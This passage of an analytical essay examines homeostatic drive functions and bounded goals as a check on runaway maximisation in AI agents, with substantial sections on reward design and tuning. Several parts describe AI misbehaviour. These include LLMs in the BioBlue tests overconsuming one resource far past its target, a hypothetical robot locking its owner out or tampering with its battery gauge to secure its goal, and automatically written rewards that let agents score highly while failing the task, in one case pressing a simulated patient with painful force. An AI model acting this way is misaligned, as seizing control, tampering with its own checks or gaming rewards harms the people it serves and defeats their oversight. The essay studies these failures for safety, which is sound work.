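In Rolf's test, an agent moves between a food square and a drink square separated by an empty square. Collecting one resource drains the other, and crossing the gap drains a little of both. Smith and colleagues repeated the test 100 times. The linear agent settled on one resource to avoid the crossings, while MORE and SFELLA agents collected both. This environment tests the argument for concave transforms more directly than the bottles environment does, because it has no final delivery to cap the rewards.

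Smith and colleagues then added a square with gold, which nothing drains, and raised its value in steps from 0.1 to 1.6. At 0.1, both agents took about the same small amount. At 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the MORE agent spent 40. MORE agents visited the gold most often when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4. When it was worth more, a few visits brought them close to the function's upper limit, so they visited less often.

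Smith and colleagues count SFELLA's response as an advantage, since it gained a lot of gold for a small loss of food and drink. MORE's lack of response may appeal more to someone worried about runaway maximisation. Under SFELLA, a large enough gain can in principle offset any loss, while MORE limits how much loss a gain in gold can offset. The choice depends on whether the designer expects a very large reward to be a real opportunity or an error in the reward signal.

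### BioBlue: language models and setpoints

In 2024, Pihlakas and Pyykkö built eight grid worlds to test agents on homeostasis, diminishing returns, sustainable use of resources and sharing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave language models similar problems in plain text, without the grid. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten times each on four tasks of 100 steps. The model received the current levels and the reward for its last action, and replied with an amount to consume.

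Both models could usually hold one level near a target despite random disturbances. With two independent levels, they often started well and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one trial, GPT-4o mini's requests for the second resource rose from 15 units at step 31 to 20 at step 32, 25 at step 33 and 325 at step 99. By then, the second level was almost 11,000 units above its target, while the first was 6 below. In another trial, the model let a level rise to 48 above target, stopped consuming and brought it down to 31 above, then resumed and finished at 131 above.

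A separate task offered two objectives with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had switched by step 11 from mixed choices to choosing 10 units of the first objective and none of the second, and it was still doing so at step 100. A hint about the need for balance improved results considerably, but GPT-4o mini still showed the same pattern in one trial that included it.

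Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure rather than rank models. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an updated post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that averages over trials would hide the pattern, since failures start at different steps and affect different objectives. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but one could still count how many of the ten trials failed. The paper describes the models as neglecting the other level in the homeostasis task, but the post says this happened only sometimes.

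One of their explanations is that developers combine training rewards linearly. They point out that Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants weighted the two qualities linearly. This might explain the lopsided choices in the task with diminishing returns, because a linear sum with equal weights gives 10 and 0 the same value as 5 and 5. It doesn't explain the runaway consumption. The rewards shown to the model fell with every unit above the target, so even an agent with a linear drive (n = 1) would have stopped. GPT-4o mini was not responding to its reward, so it isn't clear that changing the reward's curvature would have helped.

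A revised abstract of *BioBlue* favours a different hypothesis, that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions. The steady sequence of 15, 20 and 25 fits this hypothesis. According to the abstract, it is still unknown why the models do this only when they have several objectives. *BioBlue* shows that stating a bounded goal is not enough to make these models pursue it. It does not show which utility shape would work better, because none of the tests compared different curvatures.

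### Homeostatic control as a check on maximisation

The case for bounded goals doesn't depend on a particular formula. In the post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge argues that objectives with a "good enough" level are likely to be much safer than objectives that an agent tries to maximise, especially if the acceptable range is broad. An agent that can easily get enough has less reason to acquire power and resources for later use. Pihlakas similarly argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of each objective and so reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour.

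Millidge argues from animal hunger that some learning systems must have objectives that an outside controller can adjust while they run. Hunger changes what an animal wants several times a day without making its behaviour incoherent, and fairly simple loops in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, drive the change. In an AI agent, such a controller could correct a badly specified reward or limit how hard the agent pursues it. Millidge proposed the reward basis model, which keeps a separate value for each type of reward, as one way to build a system with adjustable objectives.

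The post contains no experiment with an AI agent and sets no parameters, and Millidge calls the evidence for large systems speculative. He compares the brain's loops to PID controllers, which respond to an error's current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A designer would have to choose the setpoints and a strength for each response. One reader objected to blending policies because a driver at a junction may want to turn left or right, but should not steer along the average of the two.

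#### Extreme means to a modest end

An agent with a bounded goal can still go to extremes to keep the goal met. Suppose a robot's battery is at its setpoint, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its owner will unplug the charger and leave it 10 units short. Locking the owner out would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. This lowers expected drive by 0.09 if n/m = 2 and by 9 if n/m = 4. If the designer has put a penalty of 1 on locking people out, only the robot with the steeper drive locks its owner out.

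Curvature makes the robot value insurance, so the steepness that keeps it from neglecting its needs also increases its incentive to take control. Capping the drive at 36 would reduce the value of the lock to about 0.03 in both cases, but a capped drive can make an agent gamble when it is near a fatal limit. The broad acceptable range that Millidge suggests would stop the robot from reacting to small deviations, but not from insuring itself against large ones.

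Smith and colleagues consider the related result that optimal policies tend to seek power, and suggest giving the agent a separate objective of preserving people's autonomy. In the example, this objective would have to count for more than 9 to protect the owner from the steeper robot.

The robot could also tamper with its battery gauge. Millidge gives bulimia as a human example of cheating a control loop, because vomiting after a meal leaves the feeling of having eaten without the calories. He suspects many people would remove their own control loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure that never faded.

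#### One bad objective against all the others

A steep penalty, like a large inner exponent, can make an agent sacrifice several objectives for one. Under SFELLA, raising an objective from −5 to −4 adds 94 to the total, while letting another fall from 0 to −3 subtracts 19. The agent would lower four objectives from 0 to −3, subtracting 76, to raise the worst one from −5 to −4. The same curvature limits the damage, since lowering all four to −4 would subtract 214. But if the agent can barely improve one objective, perhaps because a sensor is broken, it could keep all the others in a poor state indefinitely.

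An agent with many objectives may also do nothing. Almost any useful action harms at least one objective, and Smith and colleagues warn that inaction can then score highest. Suppose an action adds 1 to each of nine objectives and subtracts 3 from a tenth. The action scores +6 under a linear sum but about −13 under SFELLA, so the SFELLA agent stays idle.

Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human for help when the concave function rules out an action the agent would have chosen using a linear sum, and the agent has no other usable plan. The agent in the example would ask, but if its designer had measured every objective in units ten times as large, the same action would score +0.5 under SFELLA and the agent would go ahead without asking.

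## Can survival or typical states fix the parameters?

Switching units or raising an exponent can change an agent's priorities, so a designer appears free to choose any priorities. The main reply is that facts about the body determine the right drive function. The two kinds of fact proposed are how often the body is in each internal state and how likely it is to die in that state.

### Drive as improbability

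In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is the same thing as surprise, a measure of how improbable it is for an organism to be in its present internal state:

D(H) = −ln p(H)

Here H is the internal state and p(H) is its probability, so a rare state has a high drive. They take the idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which organisms act to keep surprise low. They suppose that evolution has limited each species' range of internal states, and that p describes how often its members occupy each state.

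If an internal variable follows a normal distribution around its setpoint with standard deviation σ, then −ln p is x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The constant has no effect, because reward is a difference between two drives. For several independent variables, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

D = Σ x_i²/(2σ_i²)

This is the drive function with n = 2, m = 1 and weights of 1/(2σ_i²). Each weight is half the variable's statistical precision, 1/σ_i², so the variables that the body regulates most tightly have the largest weights.

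Suppose an animal's energy typically varies with a standard deviation of 4 units and its water with a standard deviation of 2. The weights are then 1/32 for energy and 1/8 for water. At a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 2, one unit of food lowers the drive by 0.16 and one unit of water lowers it by 0.38, so the animal drinks. With equal weights and the same exponents, it would eat.

Measuring water in half-units changes nothing, because the deviation and σ both double. The weights resemble those from Bryson's rule in this respect, with the largest acceptable deviation set at about 1.4σ. Improbability also puts different needs on a common scale. If body temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, one degree of fever is as improbable as a food deficit of about 13 units.

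This answers the problem of weights well but the problem of exponents less well, because the exponents come from assuming a normal distribution. If large deviations are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the drive has a different shape. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, the drive steepens only up to about 1.7 scale units from the setpoint. Beyond that, it rises less and less steeply, so an animal that far out would gamble.

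Keramati and Gutkin start from their formula and propose that the organism's states follow the matching distribution, p ∝ e^(−D), rather than deriving the exponents from a measured p. Almost any drive function that keeps rising can be converted into a distribution this way, so the equivalence alone gives no reason to prefer n = 4 to n = 2.

Even the setpoint can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a hormone level has a median of 5 and its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most probable level is 5 on the logarithmic scale but 3.9 on the ordinary scale, because converting between the scales stretches some intervals more than others. The modeller therefore has to choose which scale defines the drive.

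### Why independent needs do not inhibit each other

If hunger and thirst vary independently, p is the product of their separate probabilities whatever their distributions, so −ln p is a sum with one term for each need, as in the normal case. Thirst then has no effect on how much a meal lowers the drive.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula produces inhibition between needs only if m is greater than 1, and then the drive is not a sum of separate terms. Anyone who accepts both m > 1 and D = −ln p is therefore assuming that the deviations are statistically dependent, and that large ones tend to occur together. A severe food deficit is then less surprising in an animal that is also very thirsty, so relieving it removes less surprise.

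This assumption is plausible, since an animal that is ill or lost may well run short of both food and water. It would also allow a new test of inhibition, because species that are rarely hungry and thirsty at the same time should show less of it.

But accounting for dependence between deficits can produce absurd rewards. Suppose food and water deficits are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. An animal with a food deficit of 1 and a water deficit of 3 has a drive of 4.67. If its food deficit grows to 1.5, its drive falls to 4.50, because animals that thirsty are usually hungrier than this one, so it would be rewarded for losing food. Keramati and Gutkin's formula never rewards an animal for a growing deficit, but a drive based on a distribution estimated from real bodies might.

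### Drive as the hazard of death

Survival seems a firmer basis than typicality, because a state can be common and still harmful. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, suggest that survival constraints could avoid some of the theory's problems. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme et al. also argued that the drive function's properties are compatible with ecological survival curves. This is a modest claim, since many functions rise as survival becomes less likely. Fixing the parameters would require deriving their particular values from survival.

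Let the hazard h_t be the probability that an animal still alive at step t dies during that step. Its chance of surviving a series of steps is the product of the separate chances, (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

ln S = Σ ln(1 − h_t)

For small hazards, ln(1 − h) is approximately −h. When the hazards along the way are known, maximising survival therefore means minimising their sum, and −ln(1 − h) can serve as the drive.

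If hunger and thirst are independent causes of death, the animal survives a step only by surviving both, so their contributions to the drive add up, which again amounts to m = 1. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) combines starvation and external danger in this way in a model of fruit flies.

The table gives invented but plausible daily risks for an animal.

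| Deficit | Risk of death from hunger | Risk of death from thirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 15% |
| 4 | 3% | 60% |

At a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 2, eating one unit lowers the summed daily risk of death from 4.2 to 3.5 per cent, while drinking one unit lowers it to 1.7 per cent. The animal therefore drinks. This comparison doesn't require anyone to choose a weight, because both needs are measured in deaths per day.

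No single exponent fits these curves. Doubling the thirst deficit from 1 to 2 multiplies the risk by 6, a power of about 2.6. Doubling it again multiplies the risk by 20, a power of about 4.3. For hunger, the two powers are 1.3 and 2.6. Each need would require its own exponent, and that exponent would have to rise with the deficit, which Keramati and Gutkin's formula does not allow.

#### Inhibition through overlapping risks

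Some inhibition returns if the drive is the probability of death rather than −ln(1 − h). An animal can die only once, so the total risk is a little less than the sum of the separate risks, and a meal reduces it less when the animal is likely to die of thirst. Reducing a food deficit from 3 to 2 lowers the total risk by 0.70 percentage points when thirst poses no danger, by 0.68 points when the risk from thirst is 3 per cent, and by 0.28 points when it is 60 per cent.

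That effect is too small to account for the inhibition Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain. In the earlier example with n = 4 and m = 2, adding a water deficit equal to the food deficit cut the value of food by 42 per cent. Overlapping risks would cut it that much only if thirst alone had a 42 per cent chance of killing the animal in the period considered. I doubt that thirsty rats in laboratory experiments are usually that close to death. The rest of the inhibition could come from interacting causes of death, for instance if digesting a meal used up water the animal could not spare, but a researcher would then have to measure that interaction.

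#### Logarithms and gambles

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, turns survival into a reward that an ordinary learning algorithm can use. At each step, the agent receives the logarithm of its chance of surviving to the next step. Yoshida proves that the expected sum of these rewards is a lower bound on the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving throughout. Raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum chance of survival, but when outcomes are uncertain, a policy with a higher bound can still have a lower actual chance of survival than another policy.

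Suppose the earlier S-shaped function gives the probability that the bird at dusk dies overnight. At a deficit of 9, the bird has a 31 per cent chance of surviving if it takes the certain meal of 2 units, and a 38 per cent chance on average if it takes the coin toss for 4 units or nothing. But the logarithm of the survival probability is −1.18 for the certain meal and averages −1.54 over the two outcomes of the coin toss, so an agent trained on Yoshida's reward takes the certain meal and is more likely to die.

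The logarithm makes this S-shaped drive steepen everywhere, which removes the gamble near the fatal limit. When all the hazards are small, the logarithm has little effect and the two objectives are nearly equivalent. They differ in emergencies, when the designer's choice between them most affects the agent's survival.

#### Discounting from danger

Survival might also determine the discount factor. Jiang and colleagues find that their flies discount the future without any parameter for it, because a danger ten days away matters only if the fly is still alive then. With a constant background hazard of 0.1 per day, the daily discount factor is 0.9, and a small extra danger in ten days shortens expected life 35 per cent as much as the same danger today. With a hazard of 0.2, the discount factor is 0.8 and the figure falls to 11 per cent.

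This holds for an animal that maximises its expected lifespan. If it instead maximises its chance of reaching a fixed date, such as the first day of spring, every hazard before that date counts equally, with no discounting. "Survival" is therefore an incomplete objective unless it specifies which of these the animal maximises.

### Who supplies the curve?

Jiang and colleagues model the starvation hazard as e^(−cM), where M is the fly's energy reserve as a fraction of its maximum. They set c to 3.9 because a fly with full reserves lives for about 50 days. They assume the exponential shape and know of no experiments that measure how the hazard depends on reserves, although they think such experiments would be straightforward.

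The shape strongly affects behaviour. In one version of the model, forming a long-term memory uses a tenth of the maximum reserve. This raises the daily risk of starvation by 1 percentage point for a fly with full reserves and by almost 7 for a fly with half its reserves. A hungry fly should therefore tolerate more external danger before forming a long-term memory, which fits the finding that starved flies stop forming energy-intensive memories of unpleasant events. Jiang and colleagues also consider flies that starve only when their reserves reach zero. For these flies, forming the memory adds no immediate risk of starvation unless it empties the reserve.

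An experimenter could settle the matter for flies. Yoshida's test agent has no such fact behind it. It moves around a grid of nine squares with a battery level E between 0 and 100, and its chance of surviving each step is

exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

Taking the logarithm gives a squared deviation with a setpoint of 60 and a weight of 1/1000. At full charge, the agent has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving the next step, which is unrealistic for a battery. Eating a harmful object halves its chance of survival, which reduces the reward by as much as being 26 points away from the setpoint for one step. If Yoshida had used 250 instead of 1000, the equivalent distance would have been 13 points.

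Yoshida criticises earlier work for hand-crafted rewards that do not guarantee survival. His proof addresses this problem by connecting the reward to a stated chance of survival, but it doesn't determine the survival curve, which he also chose by hand. Yoshida and Man likewise chose the probabilities behind the improbability-based drive of their food-sharing agents.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) defines survival in terms of reward, so survival cannot be used there to work out what the reward should be. The designer, or whoever the agent works for, supplies the reward function. An agent's run ends when its budget reaches zero, and a negative reward larger than the remaining budget ends it at once.

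A machine can have an independent hazard if it looks after something that can die. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) defines the hazard as a patient's probability of dying in the next time step, given the patient's condition and treatment, and sets survival of the stay in intensive care as the objective. The paper's idealised version assumes that this hazard is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, but the risk exists whether or not anyone builds an agent. The effects of low blood pressure and low oxygen on mortality would then determine how much each counts against the other. However, a doctor would distinguish between a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves with severe brain damage, while this objective gives both the same score.

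The comparison with death is even looser for a robot. A robot with a flat battery can be recharged, but one with a burnt-out motor may be scrap. A hazard function that counts both as death gives them equal importance. To distinguish them, the designer has to assign a penalty to each, which means choosing weights again.

### Typical states depend on earlier behaviour

Another difficulty with treating drive as improbability is that a variable's spread depends partly on how tightly the animal controls it. An animal beside a river seldom gets thirsty, so its body water has a small σ and a large weight. An animal in a desert may have a larger σ, and so a smaller weight on water, even if each unit of thirst is just as dangerous.

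The tank with a heater from the discussion of Bryson's rule can show the circularity in numbers. Suppose the controller can both heat and cool the tank, and that without control, random disturbances would give the temperature a standard deviation of 1 degree after an hour. With the original weights of 1/4 on error and 4 on effort, the temperature has a long-run variance of 2. The improbability rule then gives an error weight of 1/(2 × 2), or 1/4, which is the original weight.

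Now suppose the designer lowers the weight on effort from 4 to 1. The controller works harder and the variance falls to 1, so the rule raises the weight on error to 1/2. The larger weight tightens control and reduces the variance further, which raises the weight again, until it settles at 1, four times its original value. The temperature's typical states therefore fix its weight only after the designer has chosen the weight on effort.

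The setpoint has the same problem. If a robot has poor access to a charger in its first months and its battery is usually half full, a half-full battery becomes its least surprising state. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a related theory in which body weight has no target and settles where opposing influences balance. They argue that such a settling point is mathematically equivalent to a setpoint. The equivalence may help describe behaviour, but it does not show that the body does well at that weight.

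*The Homeostatic Logic of Reward*, by Morville, Friston and colleagues, criticises earlier theories partly for using unprincipled drive functions. It argues for active inference, the free-energy principle's account of behaviour, in which an agent acts to bring about the states it expects to occupy. Evolution might have set those expectations for an animal, but the designer of a newly built robot has to supply them or choose the experience from which the robot learns them.

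### Letting evolution choose

Keramati and Gutkin describe m, n and the setpoint as free parameters of an evolutionary process, and these parameters eventually determine how often members of the species occupy each internal state. In this account, typical states therefore result from the drive function that evolution shaped. Measuring those states could reveal which parameters evolution selected, but would not explain why it selected them.

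Survival cannot be the whole explanation either, because natural selection favours reproduction. Suppose a female bird that keeps her reserves full has a one-in-ten chance of dying each season and raises one chick per season. Another uses 3 units of her reserves on breeding, has a three-in-ten chance of dying and raises four chicks. If both also breed in the season in which they die, the first raises 10 chicks over an average life and the second about 13. Selection may favour the second, although she lives a third as long. The second bird's drive function should treat a deficit of 3 as normal during the breeding season, but one derived from the hazard of death would penalise it. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival serves reproduction and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves.

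Evolution is also unlikely to have set some priorities in detail, such as the weight of law school against an evening with friends. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, accept that evolution built dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But they doubt that these mechanisms explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam, and they suggest that people also learn setpoints for things such as money and professional status.

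*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning* (Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, 2010), which Keramati and Gutkin cite, describes a general way to imitate evolution on a computer. Researchers choose a range of environments and a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life. They then try many reward functions, let agents learn from each, and keep the one whose agents have the highest average fitness. This reward function need not copy the fitness function. A short-lived agent may do better with a reward for an intermediate step, since it might otherwise die before discovering what the step leads to.

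Such a search could replace guesswork about n, m and the weights, but someone still has to choose the fitness function, the environments and the set of candidates. If every candidate has Keramati and Gutkin's form with n > m > 1, the search cannot find the S-shaped drive that would save the bird at dusk. If the fitness function is average energy at nightfall rather than survival until morning, that drive gains no advantage, because the certain meal and the coin toss provide the same average energy.

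An outside score can directly imply an exponent, as in an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe. People stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their payoff depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. The researchers' payment scheme therefore set the same priorities as a drive function with a very large n. Participants weighed the size of each offer and the imbalance in their zoo about equally, a pattern that the model reproduced with intermediate exponents.

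The fitness measure similarly influences a robot's weights. Suppose a delivery robot is low on charge and has a 10 per cent chance of being stranded on its next trip. If the designer counts a rescue as a loss of 5 deliveries, the trip is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 deliveries on average, so a search would favour a weight on battery charge low enough that the robot makes the trip. If a rescue counts as a loss of 20 deliveries, the trip is worth −1.1, and the search would favour a higher weight that sends the robot to its charger first.

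## Is tuning a drive function reward engineering?

A designer who derives a robot's battery weight from the cost of rescuing it can justify the number without referring to how the robot behaves, but one who lowers the weight because the robot keeps returning to its charger cannot. Both are still choosing a reward, and some short algebra shows how much of it they choose.

### From drive reduction to a penalty on drive

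Suppose an agent takes L steps. Its drive is D_0 at the start, D_1 after the first step and D_L at the end. Its discounted drive-reduction rewards add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … + γ^(L−1)(D_(L−1) − D_L)

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. D_1, for example, appears as −D_1 and as +γD_1, which leaves −(1 − γ)D_1. In the same way, D_2 leaves −(1 − γ)γD_2. If the path ends at the setpoint, D_L is zero, so the total is

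D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)

This is the formula from the shivering example. D_0 is fixed, so when γ is below 1, the path with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of drive.

Keramati and Gutkin state the theorem only for paths that end at the setpoint. If a path ends anywhere else, and the sum in brackets includes D_L, the total has a further term, −γ^L D_L. This term matters when a path can end in death. Suppose an agent with a drive of 4 can either die after one step with a drive of 5, or stay at 4 for two steps and reach its setpoint on the third. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of drive is 5 for the first path and 7.6 for the second, so an agent that minimised this sum would choose to die. The discounted sums of reward are −1 and 3.24, so an agent that maximised reward would choose to live. On a path that never ends, the further term shrinks to zero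 as long as the drive stays bounded, and the two objectives agree again.

A peer reviewer of the 2014 article raised the related objection that the argument for discounting seemed to treat every path as possible, although a body that reaches 45 °C cannot recover. Keramati and Gutkin responded with their simulations, in which agents turn back before they reach extreme states. The simulations show how an agent might avoid fatal paths, but they do not extend the proof to those paths.

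#### Splitting the reward

One can also divide each reward into two parts:

D_t − D_(t+1) = (D_t − γD_(t+1)) − (1 − γ)D_(t+1)

The first part is an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra reward to guide its learning, for instance by rewarding a robot for each step towards a door. Careless shaping can change what the agent ends up doing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and at each step the agent receives an extra reward of γ times the new potential minus the old one. Over a whole path, these extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started. In a homeostatic agent, the potential is −D and the total is D_0. Yoshida and colleagues mention this connection between homeostatic reward and shaping only in passing.

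The second part is an ordinary penalty, a fine of (1 − γ)D for each step.

An agent has a single need, with n/m = 2 and γ = 0.9. It starts with a deficit of 4 and eats at each step, so its deficit falls to 3, then 2, then 0, and its drive falls from 16 to 9, then 4, then 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-reduction reward | 7 | 5 | 4 | 14.74 |
| Shaping part | 7.9 | 5.4 | 4 | 16.00 |
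| Penalty part | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.26 |

If the agent instead waits for one step and then eats everything it needs in one meal, its drive is 16, 16, 0 and 0. The shaping part again adds up to 16, but the penalties add up to −1.6, so the total is 14.40 and eating gradually is better. With n/m = 1, waiting is better, with a total of 3.60 compared with 3.52 for eating gradually. The shaping part makes up most of the reward in this example, but it is the same for both paths, so their totals differ only because of the penalties.

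Penalizing the agent by D units at every step, without any reference to homeostasis, would produce the same best policy on such paths. Choosing the shape of D therefore means choosing the reward function. Defining the reward as drive reduction adds a useful learning signal, but the designer still makes that choice.

### How many numbers there are to choose

For N needs, the formula has N setpoints, N weights and two exponents, and the agent also needs a discount factor. If all reward comes from the drive, multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so only N − 1 of the weights are free. That leaves 2N + 2 free numbers, or six for two needs and ten for four. In an animal, biology supplies the setpoints, which reduces the ten numbers for four needs to six. Counting a surplus differently from a deficit would require at least one more number for each need.

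The peer reviews that the journal eLife published with the 2014 article discuss this freedom. eLife had at first rejected the article, then reconsidered it after an appeal. One reviewer, who introduced himself as the originator of the free-energy principle, objected to the theory's claim to be normative, meaning that it explains behaviour as the best way of achieving some objective. He wrote that adding ad hoc parameters such as n and m to the objective destroys "any uniqueness or optimality properties" of the explanation. He made the same complaint about the discount factor, which he thought should follow from how unpredictable the world is.

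His point applies wherever the exponents reverse a decision. The animal with a food deficit of 3, a water deficit of 2 and a triple weight on water drinks when n = 2 and eats when n = 4. Each choice is optimal under its own drive function, so optimality alone doesn't explain either. But the reviewer's own approach has a similar gap, because deriving drive from improbability requires someone to supply the probability distribution.

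Another reviewer doubted that the theory could be falsified, because its quantitative results seemed to come "purely by fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". At a minimum, the reviewer wanted to see the model, once fitted to one set of data, reproduce other data without being refitted.

In the second round of review, one reviewer observed that Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence between seeking reward and keeping the body stable depends on how they define reward. The reviewer was right, because the proof uses no property of the drive D except that it is zero at the end of the path. It would work just as well if D were a robot's distance from a wall. Keramati and Gutkin added the words "Within this framework" to their abstract.

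### How people tune rewards in practice

Free parameters matter more because designers usually don't set them by a principled method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 surveyed experts in reinforcement learning had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

The experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

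Choosing these four rewards is nearly the same task as choosing a drive function. If each need has a deficit of 1 when present and 0 when absent, any table in which each additional need makes the state worse matches some drive function, apart from a constant that does not affect the best policy. For example, suppose a designer wants a penalty of 1 for hunger, 0.5 for thirst and 1.2 for both together. Weights of 1 and 0.33 with m = 1.58 produce these penalties, to within rounding. The inner exponent has no effect because 1 raised to any power is 1.

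Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of four rewards with different discount factors, learning rates and learning algorithms. Some sets worked well in one setting and badly in another. When they ranked the sets by score, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. An exponent picked because an agent learned well with it could have the same defect. The best value might change with the learning algorithm, even if the agent's body and needs did not.

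They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world. Of these, 68 per cent overfitted their rewards to their algorithm or its settings. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote rewards whose best policy was not the one they intended. Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' tendency to use each reward to rate a single situation and action, while the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. It is easy to make the same mistake with drive-reduction rewards. In the earlier example, the agent that waits gets a single reward of 16 for its large meal, which looks better than rewards of 7, 5 and 4, but with n/m = 2 waiting is the worse path.

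#### Rewards for driving

Self-driving cars provide similar evidence, which is useful because results from a toy world might not carry over to serious engineering. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications. Driving resembles regulating a body in that the designer has to combine progress, collisions, fuel, comfort and other concerns into one number. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights by trial and error.

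In 13 of the publications, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. As a general rule, Knox and colleagues recommend that a reward "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A drive function fits this advice better than most of the driving rewards, because it scores the state of the body and gives no credit for how the agent reached it.

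Knox and colleagues also offer eight checks for a reward function. One is to work out which gambles the reward function makes as attractive as a guaranteed outcome, and then consider whether people would accept the same risks. A designer can apply this check to a drive function before training, because the exponents and weights determine which gambles those are.

#### Letting a language model do the tuning

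Since then, researchers have passed much of the tuning to language models. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions in code, the system trains an agent with each, and the model revises the best one after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent across eight rewards. Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. The same procedure would suit a drive function with adjustable weights.

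The rewards these systems write usually lead to much higher scores than rewards written by people, but higher scores do not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of the researchers watched simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural, although two raters is a very small number. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

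*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports how often such failures happened on 20 tasks with robotic hands. Of the rewards that Eureka produced, 21.2 per cent gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4 per cent let the agent collect high reward while failing the task. For URDP, a newer system, the rates were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent. The paper promotes a competing method, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the results for both systems show that people still need to check what an automatically generated reward encourages.

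### What the fitted parameters predicted

Keramati and Gutkin responded to the charge of fine-tuning by citing two experiments. In both, they had fitted the parameters to the first part of the data and used the same values to predict the rest.

In the first experiment, rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the rats learned to counteract it when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin set the parameters using data from the eight training days, then used them to predict the rats' temperature on the days without ethanol and on the day it returned.

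In the second experiment, thirsty birds could peck a key for water. One group received the water by mouth and the other through a tube into the stomach, and only the first group learned to peck. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the model to these results and used it to predict the results of a different test, in which the birds received varying shares of their water by each route. The total amount of water determined when they stopped, whatever the route.

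This is a fair answer to the reviewer's request, but it reveals little about the exponents. Any drive function with its minimum at the setpoint implies that a bird stops drinking there. The ethanol result depends mainly on how fast the animals learn and how their temperature responds, since almost any drive that rises with deviation makes a large drop in temperature worse than a small one. Such successful predictions support the idea that animals learn to reduce deviations, but they would probably have succeeded with many other values of n and m.

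Keramati and Gutkin say that the essential patterns hold for a wide range of parameters. The derivation supports this for the four behaviours they set out to explain, since every pair of exponents with n > m > 1 produces all four. Those results therefore don't require fine-tuning.

The same robustness is a disadvantage to anyone who needs a specific exponent, because the theory's best-supported results don't determine one. If a pattern appears at both n = 2 and n = 4, observing it cannot show which value is right, and the choice between food and water may depend on that value.

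### Computing a reward inside the body

Yoshida and colleagues say that a homeostatic agent needs no external reward system. They are right in the sense that the agent calculates its own reward. Nobody has to hand out points or assign a value to each food. If the agent finds a new fruit that supplies 2 units of energy, the drive function already determines what the fruit is worth at every level of hunger.

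The agent calculates its reward internally, but the rule it uses comes from outside, just as a thermostat measures its own error against a temperature that someone else set. In the same paper, Yoshida and colleagues describe the exponents as free parameters and introduce their list of behaviours with the condition that one chooses suitable values.

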